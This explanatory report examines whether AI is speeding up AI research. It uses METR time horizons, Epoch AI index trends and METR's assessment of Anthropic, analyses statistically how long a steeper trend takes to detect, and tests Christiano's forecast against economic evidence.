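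METR's time horizon used to double about every seven months. After the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, it was doubling every three to four months, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). *METR Time Horizons* discusses growing computing power and reinforcement learning as possible explanations, and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 unless AI makes research much faster. By April 2026 the horizon had reached about 17 hours, but Globaia notes that METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. The test is running out of hard tasks, which makes it harder to tell whether the feedback loop is getting stronger.

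Epoch AI's index can still measure gains. Its best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend. One high score can't show whether the trend has become steeper. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* raised the same problem about an earlier jump in 2026, which might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute. Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

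### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. METR staff spent eleven weeks between August and October examining Anthropic's benchmark results, computing power, staffing and use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

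Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the published figures. METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

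AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR measured something narrower. Messy, open-ended work may not have improved at the same rate. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's relatively slow progress before late 2025 makes the later increase look larger. However, the newest unreleased models made METR more confident that the change was lasting.

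METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the rate of progress has doubled, it would have risen to 1.2 times its earlier level without AI's extra help, and that help multiplied it by about another 1.7. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

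There is some tension between METR's estimate and the staff polls, because even the highest self-report does not fully explain the benchmark trend. If computing power provides half of all progress and its contribution has not sped up, a 1.9-fold overall speedup requires software progress to be 2.8 times as fast. With labour weighted at one-third, staff who are 12 times as productive raise research effort only about 2.3-fold. For λ between 0.5 and 1, that makes software progress 1.5 to 2.3 times as fast. New training methods could account for the remaining speedup, or the benchmarks may overstate the gain.

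Anthropic makes public only part of what it reports about the speed-up from AI. According to Brinsa, the public version of its August 2026 risk report described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold, while the private version put the central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 2026 were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

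The acceleration may continue, since METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it over the next year, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR forecasting study gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029. METR's new estimate concerns benchmark scores at one company, so it does not settle that forecast, but a doubling by October 2026 makes those probabilities look low.

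### How long a steeper trend takes to show

Suppose the best score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by 14 points a year and then starts rising 1.5 times as fast, by 21 points a year. After six months, the best score would be only 3.5 points above the old trend.

That is not much larger than the error in a single score. Epoch AI scores Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which suggests a standard error of about 2 points. Models also differ in ways unrelated to the trend, such as how much their developers trained them on similar tasks, so the total scatter could easily be 3 points.

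Imagine that a leading model comes out every two months and that an observer has two years of scores from before the change. The observer fits one line to those 12 models and another to the m models released since. If the scatter is σ points, the standard error of the difference between the two slopes is

σ × √(1/S(m) + 1/S(12)), where S(m) = m(m² − 1)/432

S(m) measures how widely the release dates are spread. The true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of passing the usual 5% significance test. With σ at 2 and seven new models, which take 14 months to be released, the standard error is 2.5 points a year, so the difference of 7 points a year is just large enough.

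| New slope relative to the old | Time to detect, scatter of 2 points | Time to detect, scatter of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 24 months | Never |
| 1.5 times | 14 months | 20 months |
| 2 times | 10 months | 12 months |

"Never" means that two years of earlier data leave the old slope too uncertain, however long the observer waits.

METR's main analysis had about a year of data after its chosen turning point. By this calculation, that is roughly enough to detect a doubling but not a 1.5-fold increase. METR could also use scores from unreleased models instead of waiting for public launches.

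Detecting a real change would be harder than in the example, where the observer knows when the slope changed and sees it change all at once. Someone who searches for the most suggestive date needs stronger evidence, because chance will make some dates look like turning points. A feedback loop would also steepen the trend gradually, so the first months would contain little of the extra speed. If computing power provides half of all progress, software progress that is 1.5 times as fast makes the overall slope only 1.25 times as steep. That change would take even longer to detect than the one in the first row of the table.

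### What can hide an acceleration or imitate one

A steady trend does not prove that the loop gain is steady. A company whose outside inputs grow by 30% a year, with r at 0.8 and k at 0.2, improves its software by 30% a year in the long run. If input growth falls to 20% while the loop more than doubles in strength, with k rising to 0.47, software still improves by 30% a year.

The effect is the same if the rate at which ideas become harder to find increases. If r falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and inputs keep growing by 30%, the AI share of research effort has to rise from 0.25 to 0.67 to keep software improving at its old rate. This could happen if reasoning models made a set of easy improvements possible and researchers are now using them up. Progress would look ordinary to an observer, even though the company had come to depend far more on AI.

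Faster growth in computing power can be mistaken for feedback from AI. If the growth rate of compute rises by half and compute provides half of all progress, the overall trend becomes 1.25 times as steep without any feedback. The trend would look the same if software progress became 1.5 times as fast instead. METR could separate the two causes at Anthropic because it saw company records that outsiders cannot see.

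Even if training compute is ruled out as a cause, extra chips could still contribute to faster progress, because a company may also use more of them for experiments or for running AI researchers. Part of the help that METR attributes to AI could therefore come from more AI rather than better AI. Comparing progress with all research inputs, including the chips that run AI researchers, would help to separate these causes, but the public part of METR's assessment does not contain enough data for this comparison.

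### Christiano's forecast

In 2022, Christiano forecast that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, it would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other fields. His median estimate was about $1 trillion. If he was right, people should be able to see signs in the wider economy before AI research speeds up that much. He also expected that people would still be able to measure the pace of AI research by how quickly models improved on standard benchmarks.

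By that measure, Anthropic had nearly met the condition by October 2026. AI's share of METR's estimated doubling is a speed-up by a factor of about 1.7. The evidence for the field as a whole is weaker, since the estimated speed-up falls to a factor of 1.4 when METR includes other developers, and not all of that comes from AI.

It is harder to say whether AI is producing that much value. Revenue is an incomplete measure, because customers often get more from AI than they pay for it. Cunningham and colleagues cite online choice experiments suggesting that consumers' benefit substantially exceeds AI companies' revenue. If a billion users each valued AI at $200 a year more than they paid, they would receive $200 billion a year in benefits that do not appear in any company's accounts.

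Businesses have reported much less. Most executives in the 2026 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite had seen no effect so far. On average, they expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8% over the next three years. Applied to the roughly $30 trillion American economy, that forecast gain would be about $240 billion a year.

The forecast therefore remains undecided. Christiano's lower figure is plausible if consumer benefits count, but the evidence for $1 trillion is weak. His expectation about measurement has held up so far, since METR's main public evidence comes from benchmark scores. But Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. The best models already solve most of the tasks, so benchmarks may not be useful for measuring progress for much longer.
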